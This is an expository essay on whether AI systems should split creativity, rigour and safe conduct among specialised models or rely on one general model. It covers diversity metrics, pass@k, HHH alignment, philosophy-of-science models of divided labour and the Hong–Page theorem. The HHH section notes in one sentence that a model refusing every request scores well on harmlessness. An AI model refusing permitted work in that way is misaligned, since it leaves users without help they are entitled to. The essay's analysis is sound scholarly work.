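# Many specialised models or one general model: creativity, rigour and safe conduct in AI systems

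## What creativity, rigour and good conduct mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. People use such models to write stories, propose hypotheses, solve mathematical problems, write software and give advice. They want invention in some of these tasks, correctness in others and good conduct in all of them. Some writers hold that no single model can supply all of this and that developers should divide the work among several specialised models. Others hold that the conflict between these aims comes from how developers train models today, and that one general model does better than several specialised ones. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use the terms "creative", "rigorous", "harmless", "trade-off" and even "many models" in different senses.

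### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, express the probability of a whole passage as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A model therefore assigns probabilities to many possible answers to a question. Creativity is how widely the probability is spread across those answers, and rigour is how much of it falls on correct ones.

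Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program draws a token. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep those probabilities at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Close to zero, the program almost always takes the most likely token. A higher temperature therefore produces more variety but also more unlikely tokens, some of which are mistakes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that the best temperature for one of their smaller models was 0.2 when it had one attempt at a programming problem and 0.8 when it had a hundred.

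Users cannot always adjust a model's temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later models accept it only when the user has switched their reasoning off, according to documentation from Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI applications. When users can't change the temperature, the model's training largely determines how varied its output is, unless they reword the prompt.

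Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues documents. If the prompt is a question, a likely continuation might be an answer, another question, or a forum reply criticising the question. Developers turn the base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which usually has three stages.

It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers. Only the text is different; the objective is the same as before. The answers may come from people or from other models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) that the answers for the "Think" version of Olmo 3, a family of open models, were about 2.3 million worked solutions generated by two other models.

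The next stage is preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the language model from producing gibberish that happens to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but adjusts the language model without a reward model, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

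The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Instead of relying on human opinion, a program checks whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the ones that pass. Olmo 3's developers also released "RL-Zero" versions that apply this stage directly to the base model, without the two earlier stages, which lets researchers see what each stage does.

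Roughly, supervised fine-tuning teaches the form of an answer, preference training teaches conduct, and checkable rewards teach correctness. None of them aims at variety. Karouzos and colleagues find that models trained in all three ways vary much less in their answers than the base model does, an effect called diversity collapse.

### Creativity, and the variety that stands in for it

A creative system produces outputs that are new, varied and valuable. Studies often measure only variety, because a program can do this by giving the model the same request ten or sixteen times and calculating how much the answers differ.

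One common measure is embedding distance. A separate network converts each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For *K* answers with embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_K$, the measure is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j),$$

that is, one minus the average similarity over all pairs. Zero means that all the answers say the same thing, and values near one mean that they have little in common. The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. It takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the table of similarities, divided by *K*, and computes $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$. If sixteen answers fall into four unrelated groups of four identical ones, the score is 4 and the embedding distance is 0.8. Since both figures come from the same embeddings, agreement between them is no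 independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues themselves note.

Neither figure depends on the quality of the answers, so sixteen unrelated pieces of nonsense would score near the top. On a mathematical problem, a model that goes wrong in many different ways will look more varied than one that is right every time, so Karouzos and colleagues compute the distance twice, once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) instead measures the share of all generated answers that are both valid and different in meaning from the rest.

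*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names counts as a repeat. A classifier trained on the team's own judgements sorts ten answers into groups, and each group counts as one distinct answer. The classifier agreed with human labels 79% of the time on a held-out set, so small differences between models mean little. A second measure, utility, also takes quality into account. Each distinct answer gets a mark from 1 to 10, and repeats get zero. Each later answer carries 0.8 of the weight of the one before, on the assumption that users lose patience.

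The two figures rank the models very differently. Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.74 distinct answers out of ten, the most of the twenty models tested, but its utility was only 2.81. Google's Gemma-2-2B gave fewer distinct answers, 5.66, and had the highest utility, 4.63. GPT-4o gave only 2.88 distinct answers but had a higher utility than the Llama model, at 3.27. Varied answers are not necessarily valuable, so a study that reports only the spread of a model's answers does not show whether the model is creative.

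In most of these studies, another language model judges value. Karouzos and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini compare stories in pairs, and it chose those of the fully trained Olmo models over those of the base model more than 97% of the time, although the trained models' stories were far more alike. A judge that reads one pair at a time cannot detect repetition across a model's stories. Karouzos and colleagues treat these verdicts as supplementary because such judges have known weaknesses on creative work. All of these measures also leave out newness in the ordinary sense, because they compare a model's answers with each other and not with what people have already written, so a set of ten different clichés would score well.

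### Rigour, and the number of attempts

A rigorous system produces correct, checkable outputs and does not assert what it cannot support. Studies mostly measure correctness. The simplest measure, pass@1, is the share of problems the model solves with a single answer. For pass@k, the model gets *k* attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct.

Chen and colleagues gave the standard way to compute it. Generate *n* answers to a problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and take

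$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over all problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the *n* are all wrong. If 2 answers out of 16 are correct, pass@1 is 0.125, pass@4 is 0.45 and pass@16 is 1. The formula assumes that each answer is an independent draw for the same prompt, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to later uses that put the number of test cases for one program in place of the number of attempts.

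Chen and colleagues also point out that pass@k is in practice the score of someone who makes *k* attempts and has an oracle pick the best. Fifteen confident wrong answers don't lower the score if the sixteenth is right. This is a fair measure of what a model can reach, but a poor one of rigour for a user who has no oracle. Such a user might instead take a majority vote, accepting the most common final answer. Voting helps when the wrong answers vary and the correct one repeats, but does harm when the same wrong answer keeps recurring. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, the Olmo 3 base model fell from 10.0% correct with one answer to 8.6% with a vote of sixteen.

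Pass@1 also has gaps. A correct final number can rest on faulty reasoning, and a program can pass its tests and still be wrong (the problems in Chen and colleagues' HumanEval set average 7.7 tests each). Pass@1 also doesn't distinguish a model that admits it does not know from one that makes something up, since both fail.

### Sixteen answers alike, sixteen answers different

Suppose two models attempt each of a hundred arithmetic problems sixteen times. The uniform model gives the same answer every time, which is correct on 93 problems and wrong on the other 7. The varied model is correct in eleven of its sixteen attempts on 80 problems. On another 15 it is correct once, while several attempts agree on a wrong answer, and on the last 5 it is never correct. The varied model's pass@1 is therefore about 56%, its majority-vote accuracy is 80% and its pass@16 is 95%.

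These invented figures are close to real ones. Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 answer each question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, sixteen times.

| | One answer | Majority of 16 | Gain from voting | Any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model (invented) | 93% | 93% | 0 | 93% |
| Varied model (invented) | 56% | 80% | +24 | 95% |
| Sixteen different final answers, one correct (invented) | 6% | 6% | 0 | 100% |
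| Olmo 3 Think | 93% | 93.4% | +0.4 | 94–97% |
| Olmo 3 Base | 56% | 80.4% | +24.4 | 94.8% |

The base model gains far more from voting than the Think model does, but a vote over sixteen of its answers is still less reliable than a single answer from the Think model. The two models perform equally well only if something can pick out the correct answer when it appears. The third row shows why the kind of variety matters. Voting helps when attempts reach the same answer by different routes, but it can't select an answer if every attempt gives a different one.

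The number of attempts can also change which model looks better, so a claim that one model is better at code is incomplete unless that number is given. On HumanEval, Olmo 3 Think solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt, while Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a written-out chain of reasoning, solved 81.2%. With sixteen attempts per problem, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

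Most of the literature on good conduct starts from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic in which an AI counts as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless" (HHH). A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can, and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right degree of uncertainty (when it claims 80% confidence, it should be correct 80% of the time) and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one is not offensive or discriminatory, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive advice.

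Honesty in this sense overlaps heavily with rigour, so good conduct is not a wholly separate quality that a developer adds at the end. The paper also acknowledges that its criteria are ambiguous and that the best behaviour "will involve a compromise between them".

Researchers usually measure how helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) a model is by comparison. Askell and colleagues gave models pairs of responses and counted how often they picked the better one, and also had people compare models in conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) mostly let paid raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and used scores learned from their choices as the reward in training. So an HHH score records what a particular group of people preferred under particular instructions. *Position* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which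 argues for a more flexible reading of HHH, collects the resulting disagreements. Some researchers take honesty to mean factual accuracy, others admitting ignorance, and others not just telling users what they want to hear. A request for a post in favour of strong national defence is harmless by itself, but perhaps not when the same user has just failed to get a post promoting military aggression. A model that refused every request would also score very well on harmlessness alone.

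### Three meanings of "trade-off"

Someone who says there is a trade-off between creativity and rigour, or between either and HHH, may mean any of three things.

The impossibility claim is that no system could be both varied and correct. A proof could establish this, but averages over existing models could not, and a single system with both properties would refute it. The claim is also a problem for anyone who wants to divide the work among specialised models, because a team of models is a system too. Advocates of specialised models need the narrower claim that no single network could have both properties but several together could. Some unavoidable conflicts come from the request itself. If a user asks for help with building a bomb, no answer serves both the user and the neighbours, and passing the request to a second model doesn't change that.

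The training claim is that current methods sacrifice one property for the other. Researchers can test this by training a base model and comparing its variety and accuracy before and after, as Karouzos and colleagues did with thirteen versions of Olmo 3. There is a similar claim about HHH training, where any ability lost is called the alignment tax. If the training claim is true, either separate models or a better training method could solve the problem.

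The neglect claim is that the developer could have achieved both properties but, with limited time and money, worked on only one. Zhang and colleagues offer some support, having found that over 90% of 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences score a model on a single answer or on its best one. A developer who tunes a model to such tests has little reason to notice that its tenth answer repeats its first. This evidence is indirect, since it shows what researchers measured and not what more effort would have achieved. If neglect is the explanation, though, dividing the work among specialised models may make matters worse, because each one needs its own data, training and testing.

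### What "many models" can mean

Proposals to use many models differ in how separate the models are.

- A mixture of experts is, despite the name, one model. Its parts train together, and a small internal network switches on a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is an example. An "expert" here need not match any subject that a person would recognise.
- One model can play several roles. The developer prompts it once to propose ideas and again to find faults in them. The weights are the same each time, so the critic is likely to share the proposer's blind spots.
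- Fine-tuned specialists start from a common base model and diverge through further training on one domain or role, and a router sends each request to one of them. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues trained on public code, is a specialist of this sort (without the router): it solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one answer, where the general GPT-3 solved none.
- Separately trained models have different data, and often different developers. They have the best chance of making different mistakes, though most of them learn from much the same internet.
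- A generator with a verifier divides the work by function. One part proposes answers and the other accepts or rejects them. They may be the same model, two models, or a model and an ordinary program.

The last design can be combined with any of the others, and its value depends heavily on the verifier. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of problems when it generated one answer to each. When it generated a hundred, picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token raised the figure to 44.5%, while picking one that passed the unit tests raised it to 77.5%.

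## The case for dividing the work among different models

The most developed argument for using several models comes from the philosophy of science. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, are optimistic that AI can make scientific breakthroughs, but they don't expect these to come from one very capable model. They point out that companies build and sell one flagship model at a time, that benchmarks rank models individually, and that forecasters ask when "the" first general AI will arrive. They think science has mostly advanced through groups whose members approached a problem differently, and that the same will hold for AI.

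### Careful inquirers and bold ones

Rigour and creativity make conflicting demands on a researcher. A careful researcher stays close to established results and moves only as far as the evidence requires, while a creative one spends time on ideas that the evidence so far counts against, most of which turn out to be wrong. In its strongest form, the argument is that both depend on how heavily a researcher discounts unlikely ideas, so even a very talented person could not simply learn to be both. Discounting unlikely ideas makes a researcher reliable but also makes them miss the unlikely idea that is true. Greater intelligence may not help much, because that idea can look just like the bad ones until someone has done the work. A community can avoid this problem because its members don't all need to have the same habit.

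Singer and Garzino Demo illustrate this with powered flight. The AI critics Felin and Holweg argue that a language model trained on late nineteenth-century writing would have judged powered flight impossible. Experts at the time agreed that it was impossible, attempts kept failing, and the *New York Times* had predicted that it would take one to ten million years. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that the Wright brothers belonged to a wider community of engineers and scientists, in which most people followed the evidence conservatively while a few pursued unlikely ideas. They propose organising AI models the same way, with some trained or instructed to be contrarian, others kept cautious, and a structure that lets successful bold ideas through.

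This only partly answers the worry. It explains how a community can tolerate bold members, but those members still have to come up with new ideas. If no model could depart from its training data, as Felin and Holweg believe, many models would be no better at this than one.

Groups also search more widely. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of DNA. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on its structure, and Watson and Crick, who worked with different theoretical tools, used those constraints to work out the double helix.

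The remaining benefit of using different models is that a varied group takes longer to agree. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether excess stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. Early studies supported the acid explanation, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule bacteria out. Research on bacteria nearly stopped, but a few people persisted, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published the decisive evidence that bacteria were the cause.

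Singer and Garzino Demo draw on the philosopher Kevin Zollman's work on how communities of researchers can settle on the wrong answer early when they share results too closely. Suppose, for example, that a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one 50%. A laboratory that tries the new treatment on ten patients has about a one in six chance of seeing four or fewer recover. If every laboratory hears of that result and drops the treatment, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If five laboratories each run their own trial before sharing results, the chance that all five see such a bad result is about one in 8,000. Waiting to share results also has a drawback, because if the new treatment were worse, more patients would receive it.

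The best amount of contact between researchers seems to depend on how they differ. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) reports simulations in which mixing people with different abilities worked best. When people differed in knowledge, they did better in the long run working in clusters of similar people, because this preserved the differences between clusters.

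### How a community should spread its effort

The idea that a community might want some of its members to back the weaker theory is older than language models. Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether researchers who are each perfectly rational could form a badly run community. In his main example, chemists want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed, so every chemist uses it. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

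In one version of Kitcher's mathematics, the chance that method *i* succeeds with *n* workers is

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn}),$$

where $p_i$ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed, so the two chances simply add up. With *N* workers in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

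$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k},$$

unless this comes to more than *N*, in which case everyone should use that method.

Suppose crystallography has at most a 50% chance of success and model-building at most 30%, *k* is 0.2, and there are twenty chemists. If they all choose crystallography, their chance of success is about 49%. Under the formula, the best split is eleven on crystallography and nine on model-building, which raises the chance to about 70%. But if there are only two chemists, both should use crystallography. Dividing the work helps when there are enough workers that an extra one adds little to the better method.

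Kitcher then finds that selfishness can help a community achieve such a split without anyone in charge. If chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of it, some will move to the less crowded method. In the example above, they settle at fourteen and six, and succeed about 68% of the time. In 2003, Michael Strevens developed a related model around the priority rule, under which whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit. Singer and Garzino Demo want to copy this feature of science by rewarding AI models for being different from one another.

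Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, instead simulated researchers moving around a grid of 10,201 possible approaches to a topic, most of them worthless, with two peaks of high value. "Controls" ignore each other and climb whatever slope they find. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, while "mavericks" avoid them. Ten controls found both peaks in 95 runs out of 100, after an average of 6,075 rounds. Ten followers never found both. Ten mavericks found both in 99% of runs, after an average of 80 rounds.

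Mavericks also helped followers. A community of 400 followers explored 17% of the worthwhile approaches, and adding just ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon conclude that a mixed community is best, but their simulation doesn't show this on its own, because 400 mavericks with no followers explored 90%. The case for a mixture also assumes that mavericks need more resources than followers, and the simulation leaves out the resources that research requires. The assumption is plausible for people, who can borrow equipment and techniques if they follow others. It is less clear for AI models, since an unusual idea takes no more resources to generate than an ordinary one, although it may take more to check.

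### Which differences between models count

Singer and Garzino Demo want models that get stuck in different places, and they think two common designs fail to provide this. In the first, a mixture of experts, the parts share a single training objective and so tend to have the same blind spots. They also divide a task without ever improving on each other's work. In the second, a single model criticises its own answers or plays devil's advocate. If its training data lacked information about some chemical interaction, it will generally miss the problem when criticising an answer as well as when writing it.

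They describe three ways in which the members of a team can differ:

- Sampling (they call it "stochasticity"). The developer runs the same model several times, at a high temperature for some runs, so that one run may escape an error in which another is stuck.
- Perspective. The model stays the same but the instructions change. When a team analyses a social crisis, one copy might reason as a neoclassical economist and another as a comparative political theorist.
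- Constitution. The models themselves differ, because they learned from different data (legal texts or biology papers, for example) or have different architectures. A system that combines a neural network with symbolic logic is unlikely to make all the mistakes that an ordinary language model makes.

Sampling may be the weakest of these in practice. *mode collapse*, a page by the essayist Gwern, describes temperature as useless in models tuned to be assistants, because raising it hardly changes their answers. That is an overstatement if applied to every tuned model, but where a model's temperature is fixed, users can't raise it at all.

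Singer and Garzino Demo also think a team's organisation matters. A small group can vote or debate. A larger task may need a hierarchy, in which a "principal investigator" model divides the work among specialised assistants and combines their results. For breakthroughs, they prefer a structure closer to that of science as a whole, where separate groups see only each other's finished work. They warn that in a single hierarchy, a cautious manager model might suppress a wild hypothesis before another model could develop it.

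### The Hong–Page theorem

Kitcher's chemists benefit from dividing their efforts between methods, since the community succeeds if either method works. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, claim a different benefit, which comes from people improving on each other's partial solutions. They found that a team picked at random from a varied pool could beat a team of the pool's best performers. Page, in *Making the Difference*, attributes this advantage to combining tools rather than holding a portfolio of them.

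The theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value *V*, one of which, *x*\*, is the best. A problem-solver is a rule φ that turns any starting solution into one at least as good, so that $V(\phi(x)) \geq V(x)$. Applying the same rule again changes nothing: $\phi(\phi(x)) = \phi(x)$. A team works as a relay, in which each solver starts from where the last one stopped. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

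1. Every solver fails to reach the best solution from at least one starting point.
2. For every solution except the best, at least one solver moves away from it.
3. One solver has a higher average result than any other.

Hong and Page draw solvers at random, where every type has some chance of selection and can come up any number of times. They conclude that, with probability one, there are numbers $N_1 \leq N$ such that $N_1$ solvers drawn at random outperform, as a group, the best $N_1$ of $N$ drawn solvers.

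The smallest case needs only two solvers and four solutions.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 ends at | Solver 2 ends at | Relay ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | d | a | d |
| b | 2 | d | b | d |
| c | 3 | c | d | d |
| d (the best) | 4 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 3.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

Solver 1 is better on average but gets stuck at c. If we pick a team of ten by tossing a coin for each place, it has a 99.8% chance of including both solvers, and a team with both always reaches d. If we instead draw a thousand solvers and keep the best ten, we will almost certainly get ten copies of Solver 1, all of which get stuck at c.

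The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem shows little more than that the best solver and some others outperform copies of the best solver alone. The random team includes the best solver, while the "expert" team consists only of copies of that solver, and the set-up ensures that extra copies add nothing. Page had applied the theorem to hiring, which Thompson considers a mistake, since an employer can't hire unlimited copies of each applicant. She also found an error. Assumption 2 requires a solver to move to a different solution but not a better one, so two solvers can alternate forever between two equally good solutions. The theorem holds only if no two solutions have the same value.

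Hong and Page also ran a simulation, though Thompson notes that their theorem doesn't apply to it. The simulation places 2,000 random values around a circle. Each solver has an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It tries each step in turn, moves if the new value is higher, and stops when none of its steps helps. There are 6,840 possible solvers, and a team of ten chosen at random did better than a team of the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result but attributes it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve algorithms. Teams she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team.

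Singer has argued since 2019 for the other reading, that diverse groups win because they consider a wider range of solutions. The two lists of solvers that Thompson prints support him. Her ten best solvers use only ten of the twenty possible step lengths between them, and three of these solvers use the same steps (6, 10 and 17) in different orders. Her sample random team uses nineteen. A team stops only at a point where none of its steps leads higher. With random values, that happens at about one point in eleven for the best team and one in twenty for the random team. Hong and Page's measure of diversity does not capture this overlap in steps, because it compares the lists position by position. By that measure, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are completely different, although both solvers get stuck at the same points.

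So variety does seem to explain the result, but it is unclear how far the result extends beyond the simulation. The simulation uses a circle of random values, which has no pattern for an expert to learn. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) lists conditions that favour random teams, including rugged problems, where good and bad solutions lie close together, and a large stock of possible search methods. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, repeated the Hong–Page simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) describes earlier research as tending to favour ability on hard technical or mathematical problems. Singer and Garzino Demo claim more than this literature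 supports when they write that Hong and Page "prove" that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on sufficiently difficult problems.

### Base models for ideas, people for judgement

Another argument for dividing the work starts from the effects of turning a base model into an assistant. In 2023 a group of AI safety researchers began to promote "cyborgism", in which a person writes and thinks together with a base model. They hold that post-training, and RLHF in particular, destroys much of what makes a model creative. They complain of diversity collapse (which they call mode collapse), a bland and hedging tone, and answers that hardly change when the user rewords the request.

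Their main tool is a kind of program called a Loom. The base model writes several continuations of a text, perhaps five to ten at first, and the program displays them as the branches of a tree. The person picks the promising branches and has the model continue them. Each chosen branch becomes part of the text the model continues from, so the person steers it without giving instructions. Some users then develop the chosen ideas with an ordinary assistant, which is better at logic and facts.

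The cyborgism writers also have a safety motive. They want people to keep the planning and the setting of goals, which they regard as the dangerous parts to hand over to a machine. (Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as a collection of separate services divides the work for safety reasons as well.)

Proponents rely mostly on their own experience with these models. One team compared a base model from the GPT-3 family with an assistant built on the more capable GPT-4, so it could not tell how much of the difference came from post-training. Proponents also acknowledge that base models sometimes repeat themselves too, and that the method suits fiction better than scientific papers, where one false claim can lead to errors in the rest of the text. They accept that users who know little about a subject will struggle to choose between branches, and that having a person read every branch is slow.

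"Destroys" is too strong a word if creativity includes value as well as variety, because the AI judge in Karouzos and colleagues' study nearly always preferred the trained models' stories. Cyborgism depends on the person to supply the value that a typical base-model answer lacks. This may work well for a novelist with time to spare, but less well for someone who needs a thousand answers.

### One model in many runs

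Many of the reasons one person struggles to be both careful and bold do not apply to a language model. A scientist who spends years on a long shot can't spend them on anything else, and may find it hard to judge an idea fairly after defending it in public. A user can ask a model for twenty wild hypotheses and then ask the same model to find their flaws in a new session, where it has no memory of proposing them and no reputation to protect.

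The philosophers' models support this objection more than Singer and Garzino Demo acknowledge. Kitcher treats his chemists as interchangeable. He imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who assigns some of them to each method, which is roughly the position of anyone who runs a model many times. He also distinguishes between believing a theory and pursuing it, and argues that someone can reasonably work on a theory they think is worse if others are already working on the better one. Weisberg and Muldoon note that a mixture of mavericks and followers is equivalent to a community of identical researchers who each mix the two strategies. In both cases the community needs its members to do different things, but the members can be the same.

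Singer and Garzino Demo concede much of this when they say that diversity of perspective can deliver the benefits of a varied group with only one underlying model. Even in their scientific ecosystem, temperature and prompting distinguish the bold groups from the others. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that single models "will always face a trade-off between accuracy and innovation".

The Hong–Page theorem compares copies of one solver with a mixed team. It requires an unlimited supply of copies, which is unrealistic for job applicants but easy to meet with software. But it also assumes that many copies achieve no more than one. Each run of a language model can produce a different answer, which is why the Olmo 3 base model solved so many more problems in sixteen attempts than in one. These runs can work alone or build on each other's work. In simulations and experiments with people,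 *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) found that the better arrangement depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

Only the argument about blind spots still holds. A different instruction can change how a model approaches a question, but it can't supply knowledge the model never acquired. Asking for boldness also won't help much if post-training has narrowed the model's range of answers. The case for using different models therefore rests on differences in their makeup, and on the claim that such models make different mistakes. Singer and Garzino Demo give good reasons to expect this of very different architectures. But they offer no measurements, and most of today's leading language models have similar architectures and were trained on much the same text.

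### The cost of working together

Singer and Garzino Demo cite studies of human teams to argue that variety brings coordination overhead, communication difficulties and personal tension. They claim that AI teams keep the benefits of variety with only "manageable, often negligible, computational costs". This is because, they argue, there is no personal friction between models with different training, and many models can run at once, so what would delay human research by years takes little computation.

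Those reasons cover personal tension and waiting time, but it is still an assumption that coordination and communication take little effort. Even when the models run at the same time, someone or something has to divide the task, pass on results, compare proposals that rest on different premises and decide when to stop. In Singer and Garzino Demo's hierarchy a manager does this, and the cautious manager who suppresses a good hypothesis is an example of coordination going wrong. Experiments on AI teams are needed to measure how much effort coordination and communication take and how often different models share errors.

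The formal models can't fill the gap, because they leave out most of these difficulties. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. In Hong and Page's relay, each solver can pick up where the last one stopped, and all of them agree on how good a solution is. These assumptions are reasonable for a computer program with a good set of tests, but much less so for the social crisis that Singer and Garzino Demo give to an economist and a political theorist, who may not agree on what would count as solving it.

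The proposal also needs a filter that passes the productive bold ideas and stops the others. When an outside test exists, the filter can be simple. Without one, the filter must be able to accept a good idea that most of the evidence counts against, and still reject the many similar ideas that are wrong. A single model doing this would have to be both bold and careful, the combination that dividing the work was supposed to make unnecessary. A panel of different models avoids this problem only if it has a reliable way to settle disagreements.

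## The case for one general model

Supporters of a single general model think that language models are useful in large part because what they learn for one purpose helps them with others, and that dividing the work among specialised models gives up this benefit. They can accept that human researchers benefit from specialising, because a person has only one lifetime to learn, but a model can learn from the literature of every subject and draw on all of it in each conversation.

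### Training once and adapting many times

Drexler's proposal of January 2019 treated general intelligence as a property of a whole collection of AI services, each focused on a task. Some readers took this to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, beginning with those that needed the least computing power. A critic who looked back at the proposal four years later objected that this picture leaves out foundation models. A developer trains a foundation model once on very broad data, then adapts it to particular tasks with a small amount of further training. (The omission is understandable, since the proposal appeared just before GPT-2.)

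The objection to specialised models is mainly about cost. Suppose training a model from scratch for one task costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task. For one task, the two approaches cost the same. For ten tasks, separate models cost $10 trillion and the general model costs about $1.01 trillion. This waste hardly mattered when training budgets were tiny, but it matters a great deal now that training is expensive.

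With a shared base, one improvement can also help every use. If a developer makes the base better at following long arguments, its versions for law, medicine and programming can all improve too once the developer has adapted them again. Faults in the base can spread in the same way.

Specialised models can still make sense. A large general model costs more to run than a small one, so a company that only needs translation has good reason to fine-tune a model for it and then shrink the result. The savings would be smaller for a job as varied as a chief executive's. Defenders of the services picture can therefore reply that general models make specialisation easier, but the objection still undermines the idea of training each specialist separately.

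This is a problem for Singer and Garzino Demo, who value differences in the models' makeup. Specialists that share a base need fewer resources, but they probably share many of its blind spots. Models with different architectures and training data are more likely to make different mistakes, but using them loses most of that saving.

### What one task teaches about another

Learning one task can help with another when both depend on the same features. A programmer who can keep track of open brackets can use that skill to write code, check it and read formulas. In machine learning, Baxter (2000) and Maurer and colleagues (2016) proved that learning a shared representation for several tasks can reduce the number of examples needed.

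Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, demonstrated a small case of this by training tiny language models on code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many brackets, and varying how much of the code kept its brackets. The experiment measured how much more predictable valid code was to each model than the same code with its brackets shuffled. For a model that had seen no brackets, the gap was −0.002, effectively zero. It rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the training mix was code with brackets, and to 0.78 when all of it was.

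The models learned part of what a checker needs by learning to predict code, though nobody had labelled any code as valid or invalid during training. This suggests that proposing and checking can draw on the same knowledge. But these two skills are very closely related, and the experiment is no reason to expect that practice at poetry will help with proofs.

### The generalist advantage theorem

Dalla Riva also gives a formal argument for general models. It starts from a finite set of "world states", which are the possible facts behind a text, such as whether a patient is a child or an adult. Each state determines how likely each next token is in a given context. A model may distinguish between two states or merge them and treat them alike.

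Suppose a model sorts the states into groups, where group *x* has total probability $\pi_x$. The lowest prediction error, or loss, that it can achieve is

$$L^* = H(Y \mid C, W) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\Big[\sum_x \pi_x\, \mathrm{JS}_x(c)\Big],$$

where *Y* is the next token, *C* the context and *W* the world state. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the state. In the second, $\mathrm{JS}_x(c)$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the states in group *x* differ in their predictions for context *c*. This second term is the excess loss. It is zero exactly when the model merges only states that make no difference to the text in its training data.

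The theorem compares a generalist with specialists on an equal mixture of tasks:

1. If the generalist has zero excess loss on the mixture, it has zero excess loss on every task in it, so no specialist can beat it on any of them.
2. If a specialist merges two states that another task distinguishes, it has a positive excess loss on that task.
3. The generalist therefore strictly outperforms that specialist on any set of requests in which the missed distinction matters.

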